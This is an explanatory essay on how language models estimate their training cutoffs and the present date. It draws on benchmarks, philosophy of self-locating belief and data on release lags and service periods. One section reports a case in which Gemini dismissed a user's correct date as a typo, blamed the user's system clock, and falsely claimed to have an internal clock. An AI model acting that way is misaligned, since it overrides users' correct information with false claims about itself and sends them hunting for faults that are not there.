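*LLMLagBench* tested models' knowledge of the news instead of Wikipedia, with a method that also works on closed models. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published from 2021 to 2025, and the researchers picked by hand 1,713 that nobody could have reliably answered before the event. A sample question of this kind, not included in the final set, asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. The same model also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

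An algorithm then looked for dates where the average score changes abruptly. It divides the sequence into segments of similar scores, with a penalty for each extra division so that it doesn't split the data at random fluctuations. A model can have several drops, and the table gives the last one, along with the developer's published cutoff and the cutoff the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Last drop |
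|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | Apr 2022 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Sep 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Sep 2022 | Mar 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Dec 2024 |

Of the 23 models with a cutoff date from the developer, 17 had their last drop before that date, three in the same month and three after it. The median last drop came three months before the developer's date. GPT-3.5's came seven months after, which would be consistent with fine-tuning on newer data, although only OpenAI could confirm that.

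Many models also had an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Eleven models from nine developers had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. A shared cause seems more likely than separate phases of training, which *LLMLagBench* suggests as a possible explanation, because nine companies are unlikely to have finished a training phase in the same week. The shared cause could be a change in the available web data or harder questions from that point on.

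The benchmark's questions currently run only to October 2025, so it can't locate a cutoff in 2026.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing

A model may score low because it lacks a fact or because it declines to give it. *LLMLagBench* instructed models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer, and counted these refusals separately. After the last drop in each model's score, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions and GPT-OSS-120B refused 32%. If a developer has trained a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, the test may find that date instead of the end of the data. Refusals can also start too early. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of world events, found that Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its published cutoff.

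Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, got around refusals by making models choose an answer. They used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. One type of question offered several values. Another offered each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. They measured accuracy only on facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure, where chance accuracy was about 27%.

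GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time but marked only 38% of the facts as known. For facts it marked as unknown, it was right 75% of the time when they dated from before its knowledge ran out, in the third quarter of 2024, and 33% of the time when they were later. Good guessing can't easily explain such a large difference, so the model had evidently retained many of the facts it marked as unknown.

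A model may also have learned about a change and still give the old answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested this with Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which changed the map used for addresses. Most models that had learned of the reform still answered from the old map unless the question named the reform. A test that didn't name it would therefore have placed these models' cutoffs too early.

### What models say about their own cutoffs

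When researchers ask models directly when their training data ends, the answers tend to be too early. In *LLMLagBench*, 17 of the 23 models gave a date before the developer's, and the other six gave the same date. The median answer was nine months early, three times the median gap for the measured drops.

Thin coverage is unlikely to explain the largest errors. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, two years earlier than the date at which its accuracy dropped. GPT-3.5 has the same published cutoff, so the newer model may have learned the date from ChatGPT replies in its training data, though nobody seems to have tested this.

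A model's claims about whether it knows individual facts can err in the opposite direction. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts until the first quarter of 2023. GPT-5's claims ended in the same quarter as its knowledge, which was also the quarter of OpenAI's published cutoff. The gap between the end of a model's knowledge and the end of its claims depends on where the researchers set their thresholds. A different setting widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven.

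Llama 3.3 also shows why one effective cutoff per model isn't enough. In *LLMLagBench*, its knowledge of news extended to September 2023, over two years beyond its knowledge of economic figures.

### Anthropic's two dates

Anthropic distinguishes between a training data cutoff, which marks the end of the data it used, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most accurate, as Temso's *AI Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) explains. The reliable date is in effect the company's own estimate of a general effective cutoff. An unofficial table in otterdays' *Premium museum expansion* lists both dates for three models:

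| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Feb 2025 | Jul 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 | 5 months |

The date a model's training data ends is easy to confuse with the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. Anthropic's help page lists the dates that its models "trained on data up until". For Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 these match the training dates in the table, but for Sonnet 4.6 the page gives the reliable date, August 2025, which is five months before its training data ends. The dates for Claude Sonnet 4 are also unclear. An earlier version of the help page listed March 2025 as the end of its training data, and another Anthropic page described its knowledge as most reliable up to that month, while *LLMLagBench* lists January.

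### Whether a model should guess a later date

A model that estimates its training cutoff from memory should usually place it later than it seems. The last months before the cutoff are thinly covered in the training data, so a model that judges by how much it knows about each month will place the cutoff too early. The self-reports fit this explanation because many were too early and none were too late, though thin coverage may have caused only some of the errors.

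The size of the correction is much harder to justify. The invented curve above gives a correction of about eight months. But if people write most of what they will ever write about an event within weeks, as with routine news, a curve of 1 − e^(−a) is more realistic, and the model's first guess would be only about three weeks early. Adding eight months would then be far too much. The invented model from the first section, whose data runs to the end of June 2025, would place its cutoff in February 2026, after its release.

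A model doesn't need to correct its cutoff date if fine-tuning or its system prompt already gives it the right one. All four Llama models in *LLMLagBench* gave their developer's exact cutoff date, so moving it later would only add an error. A better check is the latest unpredictable event that the model can recall in detail, because its data can't end before that event. Planned events, such as Biden's meeting with Xi, are unreliable for this check because text from before the cutoff can describe plans for later events.

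A later cutoff shouldn't make a model more confident about recent facts. Llama 3.3 should estimate the staleness gap by counting from December 2023, when its training data end. But when deciding whether to trust its memory of a monthly inflation figure, it should use its effective cutoff for that subject, mid-2021.

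## Two reasons to revise a belief about the time: new evidence and the passage of time

Even a language model with accurate information about its training cutoff has to work out how much time has passed since then. People revise their beliefs about the date when they get new evidence, such as the date on a newspaper, and when they allow for the days that have passed. The two nearly always happen together, as Wolfgang Schwarz (2008) notes in *How to change one's mind*. A deployed language model is unusual because it can use a date in its context as evidence, but nothing in it registers the time between one conversation and the next.

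### Beliefs that expire without new evidence

The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. Someone who learns E, and nothing else, should now have the confidence in a hypothesis H that they previously had in H on the supposition that E is true:

new P(H) = old P(H given E)

*Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time* (Bradley, 2013) uses thunder to illustrate the rule for updating on new evidence. If you are 90% confident that it will rain supposing there is a thunderclap, you should be 90% confident of rain once you hear one. The rule removes every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 100%.

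The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines self-locating beliefs as beliefs about one's own position in the world, such as "it is Sunday", rather than beliefs about how the world is in itself, such as "it will rain on Sunday". Someone who is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday should be certain on Monday that it isn't. Conditionalization can't produce that change. It rules out possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so it can't raise a probability of zero or lower the probability of a remaining possibility from 100%. The change also needs no new evidence. In *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* (2017), Spohn points out that even if he shut his eyes and blocked his ears for a day, he should still end up with a different belief about what day it is.

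In *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, Bradley (2007) distinguishes belief mutation, in which a belief changes because time passes, from discovery, in which someone learns a thing they were unsure of. A person watching a clock in a silent, curtained room discovers nothing, although their belief about the time keeps changing. A person who wonders what time it is and then checks their watch makes a discovery, so conditionalization applies. Bradley compares mutation to riding a moving walkway, where the traveler can see the destination and is only waiting to get there.

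Bradley concludes from this that mutation alone should never change how confident anyone is about what the world is like. He discusses an apparent counterexample from Michael Titelbaum. A soldier knows that an enemy barrage will stop at midday but doesn't know if he will live that long. When his watch shows midday, he becomes sure that he has survived, so he seems to have learned a fact about the world from the time alone. Bradley answers that the soldier has also learned that he was alive at midday. That seems right, and it shows how easy it is to overlook a fact about the world when learning it along with the time.

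### The prisoner

Frank Arntzenius invented a harder case in 2003, and Spohn works through a version of it with numbers. A dictator uses a fair coin to decide whether to free a prisoner within a day or hold them for three years. At 6 p.m., guards lock the prisoner, who has no watch, in an empty cell. The light will go out just before midnight if the prisoner is to be held, and will stay on if they are to go free. Suppose it stays on all night.

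At 6 p.m. the prisoner knows the time and puts the chance of release at 50%. By 11 p.m. they have only a vague idea of the hour. The middle column below gives Spohn's figures based on their sense of time alone, and the last column also takes account of the light.

| Hour | From the sense of time alone | After allowing for the light |
|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | 11% | 13% |
| 10 p.m. | 22% | 27% |
| 11 p.m. | 33% | 40% |
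| Midnight | 22% | 13% |
| 1 a.m. | 11% | 7% |

The prisoner thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is before midnight, when the light must be on, and a one-third chance that it is midnight or later, when the light is on only if release is coming. The probability of seeing a light is therefore 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. Conditionalizing on the light halves the chances of midnight and 1 a.m. and then divides all five figures by 5/6. The prisoner is now 80% confident that it is before midnight and 60% confident of release, since (0.8 × 1/2) + 0.2 = 0.6. By 1 a.m., their confidence in release has reached 88%.

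This is peculiar, because at 11 p.m. the light would have been on whichever way the coin fell. A prisoner with a watch would still put the chance of release at 50%. Arntzenius argued that a change in beliefs about the time had shifted a belief about the coin. Bradley replies that the prisoner does learn something about the world, and Spohn's arithmetic supports him. As the prisoner's beliefs about the hour spread out, the chance of release stays at exactly 50%. The whole increase comes from seeing the light on, which is evidence about the coin only for someone who thinks midnight may have passed. The LessWrong post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* goes further and denies that Arntzenius's cases need anything besides conditionalizing on evidence. That may be true of the coin, but it doesn't explain why the prisoner's beliefs about the hour spread out.

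### Moving an estimate forward

Spohn's rule for the spreading adds up all the ways of arriving at a given time:

P(now is t′) = sum of P(then was t) × P(z has passed), over every t and z with t + z = t′

If someone was unsure whether the date was June 6 or June 7, and one or two days have passed since, today could be June 7, 8 or 9. When both starting dates and both intervals are equally likely, June 8 gets 50%, because it could be two days after June 6 or one day after June 7, and each possibility has a probability of 1/4. June 7 and June 9 get 25% each. The rule assumes that mistakes about the starting date are independent of mistakes about the interval. Spohn admits that he can offer little support for this, except that he can't see how one would depend on the other. A companion rule carries all other beliefs forward and leaves beliefs about dated events unchanged.

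If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. With bell-shaped errors this gives a simple model of a person with an internal clock. While they wait:

estimate = old estimate + felt interval

variance = old variance + variance of the felt interval

When they get a reading from outside:

new estimate = estimate + K × (reading − estimate)

new variance = (1 − K) × variance

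where K = variance ÷ (variance + variance of the reading)

K is how far the estimate moves toward the reading, as a fraction of the gap between them. It is close to 1 if the reading is much more reliable than the estimate, and close to 0 if the reading is much less reliable.

Someone living alone in a cave might put the date at 10 March, give or take three days. They then judge by feel that 20 days have passed, with an error of about four days. A visitor tells them it is 5 April, and visitors are usually right to within a day.

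| Moment | Best estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 March | 3 days |
| After 20 felt days | 30 March | √(9 + 16) = 5 days |
| After the visitor's date | 5 April | about 1 day |

Here K is 25/26, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the visitor's date. Spohn recommends moving the estimate forward first and conditionalizing afterward, because the reverse order adds the uncertainty of the felt interval back after the visitor has removed it. In the cave, the reverse order would leave an error of more than four days instead of one.

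Without visitors, the uncertainty keeps growing. After ten such stretches it would be √(9 + 160) = 13 days. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the errors partly cancel. A person whose internal clock always runs slow by four days in 20 would be 40 days behind by then without knowing it.

A person's sense of time can also mislead them in a way they could have foreseen. In the blog post *Belief update*, Schwarz imagines a patient about to go into a coma who is 90% confident that the doctors will wake them after a week and 10% confident that they will do so after a day. The patient also knows that when they wake, it will feel as if a day or two has passed, however long it has been. Suppose that, based on this feeling alone, they assign 90% to one day and 1% to a week. If they move their beliefs forward by the felt interval, the week gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the day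 gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so they wake up about 91% confident that only a day has passed.

This is the wrong answer, since the patient already expected the feeling. Schwarz's alternative, which he defended in *Changing minds in a changing world*, moves each possibility forward to the next moment at which the person gets information. The one-day possibility moves forward a day and the one-week possibility a week. The feeling then counts as ordinary evidence, and because it was equally likely in both cases, the patient stays at 90% for the week. So a felt interval is useful evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if a different amount of time had passed.

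### Whether earlier beliefs matter

Spohn and Schwarz both start from what someone used to believe. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that past beliefs have no direct bearing on what anyone should believe now. His example is a teletransporter that scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her, and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden argues that we can say what the copies ought to believe without resolving this, because the answer depends on their present evidence. He would replace conditionalization with a rule that bases a person's confidence on their current evidence. Under that rule, a memory of having thought it was Sunday would be one more piece of evidence.

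Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, answers Hedden with an example. You watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out. You should think that one is left, but only because you kept the information about the first two. A defender of Hedden can reply that the memory of the two apples is itself present evidence. Schwarz thinks this reply misunderstands the rules for revising beliefs, which describe how a state of mind should develop and don't tell anyone to look up their old opinions and adopt a revised version. He writes in *Dynamic rationality* that most philosophers don't seem to believe in rules of this kind, and he complains that they rarely explain what they mean by evidence. If evidence were only what the senses currently deliver, people would have to give up most of their beliefs about a room whenever they closed their eyes.

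The dispute matters for people, but both sides reach the same conclusion about a language model that starts each conversation from the same weights.

### A model with nothing to move forward

Hedden's example of copies applies fairly literally to a deployed model's many instances, none of which continues another. Hedden holds that each copy should go by the evidence it has. Schwarz's rules need an earlier state that develops into a later one, and no state carries over between two separate conversations. The model has no stored estimate to add a day to, so it has to form a new one each time.

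Unlike the cave model, a frozen model has no felt interval, meaning no sense of how much time has passed. It does have a starting point, the end of its training data, which it may be able to date to within a few months. A model that gives its default year as the present behaves as if it had a felt interval of zero, which is different from having none. An estimate of the elapsed time has to come from general knowledge of how long models wait for release and stay in service.

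A deployed model is more like the coma patient than the person in the cave. Its weights give it the same impression of the current date after one month of service as after thirty. Anyone could have predicted this before release, so the impression is not evidence of how long the model has been deployed. A model that treats it as evidence makes the patient's mistake in every conversation.

Developers can still prepare a model for this. Schwarz prefers to read rules of rationality as partial instructions for building an ideal thinker, covering what it would do in every situation it might face. On this reading, he argues, someone who knows that interference with their memory will make their later beliefs independent of what they see today should update as if they were learning nothing. Frozen weights put a developer under a similar restriction, since the developer can only train the model to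 answer in one way that works reasonably well from release to retirement.

Someone outside the model can make up for its lack of a clock by retraining it or by putting a timestamp in its context. Retraining produces a new model with a later cutoff, while the old model revises nothing. A timestamp works like the watch in Spohn's account. Strictly speaking, someone who looks at a watch learns only that its hands point to ten, and infers the time because they trust the watch. Similarly, the model receives a line of text containing a date, and how far it should move its estimate depends on how reliable such lines are.

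If the software inserts the current date into every conversation, the model's answers about the date advance by one day per day. Each instance discovers the date from new evidence, so no single belief has changed with the passage of time. To an observer, however, the pattern looks the same as belief mutation.

An agent with dated memory, by contrast, can take an earlier estimate of the date and use its schedule to move that estimate forward. Suppose a model checks accounts every Monday and keeps a file of notes, and the last entry is dated 1 March 2027. If one run in ten fails and the next succeeds a week later, the model should give 8 March a probability of 90% and 15 March most of the rest. This is Schwarz's method, because the interval comes from what the agent could expect when it wrote the note and not from any sensation on starting up. Hedden would call the file present evidence, but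 the probabilities would be the same.

The agent also has to interpret words like "today" in its notes relative to when they were written. If a note contains the words "today is 1 March", the agent should conclude that the note was written on 1 March. If it copies the sentence unchanged on a later day, it will have a false belief about the current date. If an undated note contains the words "the deadline is tomorrow", the agent can't work out the deadline from the note alone, because it doesn't know which day the note was written.

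### The clock that Gemini does not have

In April 2025 a user of Google's developer forum posted a conversation with Gemini 2.5 under the title *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). A script they were working on had output dates in 2025, which Gemini attributed to a faulty clock on the user's machine. The user then told it that the date was April 3, 2025. In its written reasoning, Gemini judged that this was most likely a typo. It replied that the date was April 3, 2024, "according to my internal system clock and calendar data".

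Language models have no internal clock, as another user pointed out in the thread. Someone else objected that Gemini had been getting the date right a few days earlier in AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models. That could well be true, but the software could have supplied the date as text in the context, which wouldn't require an internal clock.

The date in the reply has the same day and month as the one in the user's message, and only the year is different. It would be a strange coincidence for a clock to be slow by exactly one year. More likely, the model copied "April 3" from the user and took the year from its training. Cursor's assistant seems to have done something similar when it paired the right weekday with the wrong year.

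Spohn's example of a stopped church clock fits the weights better than a running clock does. The person looking at the clock knows it has stopped. It would show ten at any hour, so in the formula for conditionalization every hour gets the same factor, the factor cancels out, and the person learns nothing about the time. Gemini's weights would likewise have favored 2024 in April 2025 and would do so in any later year. Unlike the clock, the weights do set an earliest possible date, because the present can't be earlier than the end of the training data. A reply in another thread, *Time craziness from the past* (2025), makes the similar point that time stops for a model when its developer freezes the weights.

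Calling a guess a clock reading makes it look like a measurement. In the cave model's terms, suppose a model treats its own date as accurate to one day and the user's as accurate to 30 days. K is then 1/901, and a disagreement of a whole year moves the estimate by less than half a day. If the model instead allowed for an error of six months in its own date and one day in the user's, it would accept the correction almost completely. (Bell-shaped errors are a crude description of typing mistakes and jokes, but the contrast would survive a better one.)

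The mistake also wastes people's time. One participant in the thread warned that people may search their own systems for a date fault because the AI insists there is one, and only later realize that the AI has the wrong date. Even a corrected model may still describe itself as having a clock. After a researcher turned on web search for Gemini 3 in November 2025, the model accepted the date and wrote that its internal clock had been wrong, according to Storyboard18 (2025).

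### Confusing the clock with the world

Spohn discusses another of Titelbaum's examples, in which a man called Rip is 70% confident on July 4 that it is raining that day. He falls asleep and wakes up much later without knowing the date. He should now be 70% confident that it rained on July 4, not that it is raining today, because "today" now refers to a different day. A model that learns the date has to sort its beliefs in the same way, and it can go wrong in two opposite ways.

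One mistake is to treat evidence that the model's estimate of the date is wrong as evidence about something else in the world. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul (2026) showed a model a picture of a log with a date in 2026. The model's estimate of the present was still about 2024, and it attributed the date to a bug in the log. Gemini's theory about the user's machine was the same mistake. In both cases, the model should have moved its estimate of the present later, but it instead attributed the date to a fault in a system that was working.

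Another version of this mistake is to let the new date lower confidence in facts that don't depend on it. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of a hundred statements about events in 2023, and 95 of them are true. The model is well calibrated, and its average on the logarithmic score from the first section is −0.20. If it then learns that it is 2027 and lowers its confidence in all of them to 70%, it becomes underconfident and its average falls to −0.40, although nothing about 2023 has changed.

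Learning the date should sometimes change beliefs about the world. Bradley's thesis covers waiting, but a model that reads a date it was unsure of has made a discovery. If the prisoner hears a clock strike one while the light is still on, they can be certain of release. Likewise, a model that learns it is 2030 also learns that somebody kept it running, or at least kept its weights, until then. The date is evidence about a fact only if the two were already connected, so learning that it is 2030 shouldn't change the model's beliefs about the result of a 2023 election.

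The opposite mistake is to use new evidence only to update the estimated date. A model might be 90% confident that version 4 of some software is the newest. It then sees release notes for version 5, concludes that the date is later than it thought, and keeps recommending version 4 as the newest with the same confidence. Its date estimate has improved, but its answer is still wrong. Its 90% confidence in version 4 gets a log score of −2.30, whereas 90% confidence in version 5 would have scored −0.11.

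In these invented examples, the second mistake lowers the score per statement about eleven times as much as the first. The ratio depends on the numbers, but a difference is likely in general because the penalty for misplaced confidence has no limit. A model that becomes too doubtful about a true-or-false statement, lowering its confidence as far as 50%, never scores below −0.69, but one that stays confident in a statement that recent events have made false can score much lower. So when the version 5 notes turn up, the model should both move its estimate of the date forward and change its recommendation.

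## Estimating the date when none is given

A model that finds no date in its context can only fall back on a general estimate, which has to serve from release to retirement because the weights behind it don't change. In probability theory this is a prior, meaning the confidence someone has before seeing any evidence about the case at hand. For the date, it is the sum of three uncertain quantities:

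date now = end of training data + release lag + elapsed deployment time

A model can date the end of its training data from memory, with a correction for the thin coverage of the last few months. For the release lag and the elapsed deployment time, it has to rely on what it has read about earlier models. The probability of a particular date t comes from adding up all the ways of reaching it:

P(now is t) = sum of P(data end at e) × P(lag is l) × P(elapsed time is a), over every e, l and a with e + l + a = t

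Spohn's rule for moving an estimate forward has the same form, but it uses an interval that a person feels, while the interval here comes from the habits of developers and users.

### The target for a fixed estimate

Elapsed deployment time is the hardest part to estimate, because it changes throughout a model's service. There is still a best fixed answer under the logarithmic score. As with two possible years, that answer gives each date, however many there are, a probability equal to the share of questions that arrive on it.

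Let q be the share of questions that arrive in a given period, and p the probability the model puts on that period. Its average score is the sum of q ln p over all periods. If it used the shares themselves as its probabilities, it would score the sum of q ln q. The difference between the two is

sum of q ln(p/q) ≤ sum of q(p/q − 1) = sum of p − sum of q = 1 − 1 = 0

because ln x is never greater than x − 1. So no fixed set of probabilities can beat the shares.

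A developer could measure these shares from its logs once the model is in use. The model must rely on a forecast, which depends on when the model is released, how long it stays available and how quickly users stop using it.

### Release lags and service periods

Developers differ widely in how soon they release a model after its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for a model dated 23 April 2026, a lag of nearly five months. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 19 May 2026, almost sixteen months later. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists data up to May 2026 and a release date of 24 July 2026, less than two months later.

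The table adds five older models. Their retirement dates come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules. Most of their other dates come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a compilation that relies mainly on developers' documentation. The release date of Claude Opus 3 comes from *LLMLagBench*. Durations are in months, rounded. If a developer gives only a month, the duration starts from the end of that month.

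| Model | Data end | Release | Lag | End of service | Service period | Final staleness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Aug 2023 | 4 Mar 2024 | 6 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 1 Oct 2023 | 13 May 2024 | 7 | 14 Jan 2027 (planned) | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 Jun 2024 | 14 Apr 2025 | 10 | 14 Jan 2027 (planned) | 21 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 30 Sep 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | 10 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 16 | 26 |
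| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 | 8 Oct 2026 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jul 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 2 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 Dec 2025 | 23 Apr 2026 | 5 | none announced | unknown | unknown |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 Jul 2026 | 2 | 24 Jul 2027 at the earliest | at least 12 | at least 14 |

The median lag is six and a half months, and the median of the six known service periods is eighteen and a half months. Six and eighteen months are reasonable round figures to start from, although eight models with easily found dates are not a proper sample.

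A model's estimate of its lag may be badly wrong even if it has the exact cutoff date, because developers often build several models with the same cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have a January 2025 cutoff, but Google released the first in March 2025 and the second fourteen months later. A model with that cutoff can't determine from the date alone whether its lag is two months or sixteen.

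Service periods are no easier to predict. Google retired each of its four Gemini 1.5 models exactly twelve months after release, but kept Gemini 2.0 Flash for nearly sixteen. According to Google's release notes, Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August 2026, and the company was sending all requests for it to a newer model by 8 October, only eight weeks later.

Published schedules can change too. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In September, Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users but promised to keep serving them "until further notice". By 1 December it had announced upcoming deprecations that included 2.5 models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. This notice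 normally comes long after a model's training data end, so the model can't learn its retirement date from it.

### How use changes as a model ages

A model's service period sets the earliest and latest dates for the estimate, which also needs to reflect how many questions arrive in each part of that period. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) looked at several releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. Use of each new model jumped at once and steadied within a few weeks, though it sometimes kept growing afterward.

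*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually holds first place for only a few months. The ten most used models at the time of the study had together held just 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. New Claude Sonnet models mostly displaced older Sonnet models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also succeeded, but without causing an immediate drop in the use of other models, so a model's decline may depend largely on whether its own developer replaces it.

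These figures probably exaggerate how fast a typical model falls out of use, because OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy and the whole market was growing. If total use doubles in six months while a model's share halves, the model still gets as many questions as before. A model should therefore base its estimate of the date on the number of questions it gets over time rather than its market share.

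*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) offers a more suitable measure by tracking each model's use from release and comparing it with that model's peak. The time to peak is the model's age when its use is highest, and the lifespan is how long its use stays at or above half that peak. A model with a short lifespan in this sense can still receive questions for years.

Self-hosted models show how long people can keep using a model when no company forces them to switch. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) recorded the models on publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on your own machine, from February 2025 to February 2026. The most common model changed rapidly until July 2025, when smollm2:135m, a very small model, took first place and kept it. But the study counted models on servers, and some of those servers may rarely be used.

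### A worked estimate

Suppose a model's data seem to end in June 2025. Adding three months for thin coverage, in line with the median in *LLMLagBench*, moves the estimated end to 30 September. With a release lag of six months, the model enters service on 1 April 2026. It is used for 18 months and receives half of its questions in the first six. The half-and-half split is invented, since none of the studies above provides a full usage curve for a commercial model.

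| Period | Share of questions | Average staleness gap |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2026 | 50% | 9 months |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | 30% | 15 months |
| April to September 2027 | 20% | 21 months |

If questions arrive evenly within each half-year, the mean staleness gap is

(0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 15) + (0.2 × 21) = 13.2 months

which puts the average question in early November 2026. For the year, 2026 gets the whole of the first half-year and half of the next, or 50% + 15% = 65%. The remaining 35% goes to 2027. The year 2025 gets nothing, because the model wasn't yet in service, even though 2025 is the year its training data would suggest.

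Subtracting the six-month lag from the mean gap gives a mean elapsed deployment time of 7.2 months. There is a 50% chance that the model has been in service for less than six months and an 80% chance that it has been less than a year. These figures don't depend on when the data end or how long the release took, so a model that is badly wrong about its cutoff can still estimate its time in service sensibly. It needs the cutoff and the lag only to turn that estimate into a date.

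The elapsed time varies widely around its mean, with a standard deviation of about five months based on the shares in the table. If the end of the data is uncertain by two months and the lag by four, and the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(4 + 16 + 25), or nearly seven months. Better research into training data would reduce this only slightly. Even if the cutoff and release date were known, the five months of uncertainty in the elapsed time would remain.

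### Choices that change the answer

Each row below changes one assumption in the example.

| Assumption | Mean gap | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.2 months | 0% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Every day counts equally | 15.0 months | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lag of 2 months | 9.2 months | 8% | 75% | 17% | 0% |
| Lag of 16 months | 23.2 months | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
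| Lag unknown: 2, 6 or 16 months | 14.7 months | 2% | 51% | 40% | 6% |
| A tenth of questions after retirement | 15.5 months | 0% | 58% | 33% | 9% |

A model estimating the year should weight each year by its share of questions rather than days, because it makes an estimate only when it has a question to answer. If the service period is split evenly between 2026 and 2027 but the model is used more in 2026, a random question is more likely to come from 2026. Weighting by days instead makes only a small difference. A model that says 50/50 when the shares of questions are 65/35 gets an average log score of −0.69, compared with −0.65 if it says 65/35.

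However, only questions without a date in the context should count. Popular chat applications often supply the date, while a programmer's old script may not. Suppose software supplies it for 80% of questions in the first half-year but only 50% of later ones. The questions without a date then split 10 : 15 : 10 instead of 50 : 30 : 20, which works out at 50% for each year. A developer that set these probabilities from its total traffic could therefore easily make the model guess too early a date.

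The **release lag** has the largest effect in the table. With a lag as long as Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the model would never be in service in 2026, the year to which it assigns the highest probability. A model without information about its lag should spread its probability over several values. The row for an unknown lag gives six months a probability of 50% and the other two lags 25% each. That row gives 2025 a probability of 2%, which shows that the zero in the original example came from treating the assumptions as facts.

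Release habits also change after a model's training data ends. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. Anthropic's models fit that trend, with the lag falling from six months for Claude Opus 3 to two for Claude Opus 5, but the lag for Google's models grew. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a January 2025 cutoff, so its training data would have mostly covered older models, including the Gemini 1.5 models, which stayed in service for a year. It was released sixteen months after its cutoff and stayed in service for five months. Past habits are still the best guide a model has, but it should allow for more variation than its training data shows.

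Models can stay in use after their official retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers of its chat service and to programmers who asked for access. In June 2026, 34 months after the end of its training data, the model was still on the help page where Anthropic lists its models' cutoffs. Cloud companies such as Amazon set their own retirement dates for Claude, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

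The last row of the table spreads a tenth of the questions evenly over the two years after retirement. This lengthens the mean gap by more than two months. It also avoids the score of minus infinity that a model would get on its first question in 2028 if it gave that year zero probability. If no such questions come, spreading the tenth this way lowers the score by only about 0.09 per question. Automatic routing makes a long tail less likely, because an old program that requests Gemini 3.7 Flash now reaches a newer model.

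### Naming a single date

Probabilities are enough for deciding whether to search the web, but a form may require one date. The best choice then depends on what mistakes cost. Let E be the cost of each month by which the guess is too early, L the cost of each month by which it is too late, and F the probability that the true date is no later than the guess. Moving the guess slightly later saves E with probability 1 − F and costs L with probability F. The two balance when

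F = E / (E + L)

If guessing too early and guessing too late are equally bad, F is 50%, and the model in the example should name 1 October 2026. If guessing too early is three times as bad, F rises to 75% and the best date moves to 1 March 2027. If guessing too late is three times as bad, the best date is 1 July 2026, eight months before the March date, even though the model's beliefs are the same.

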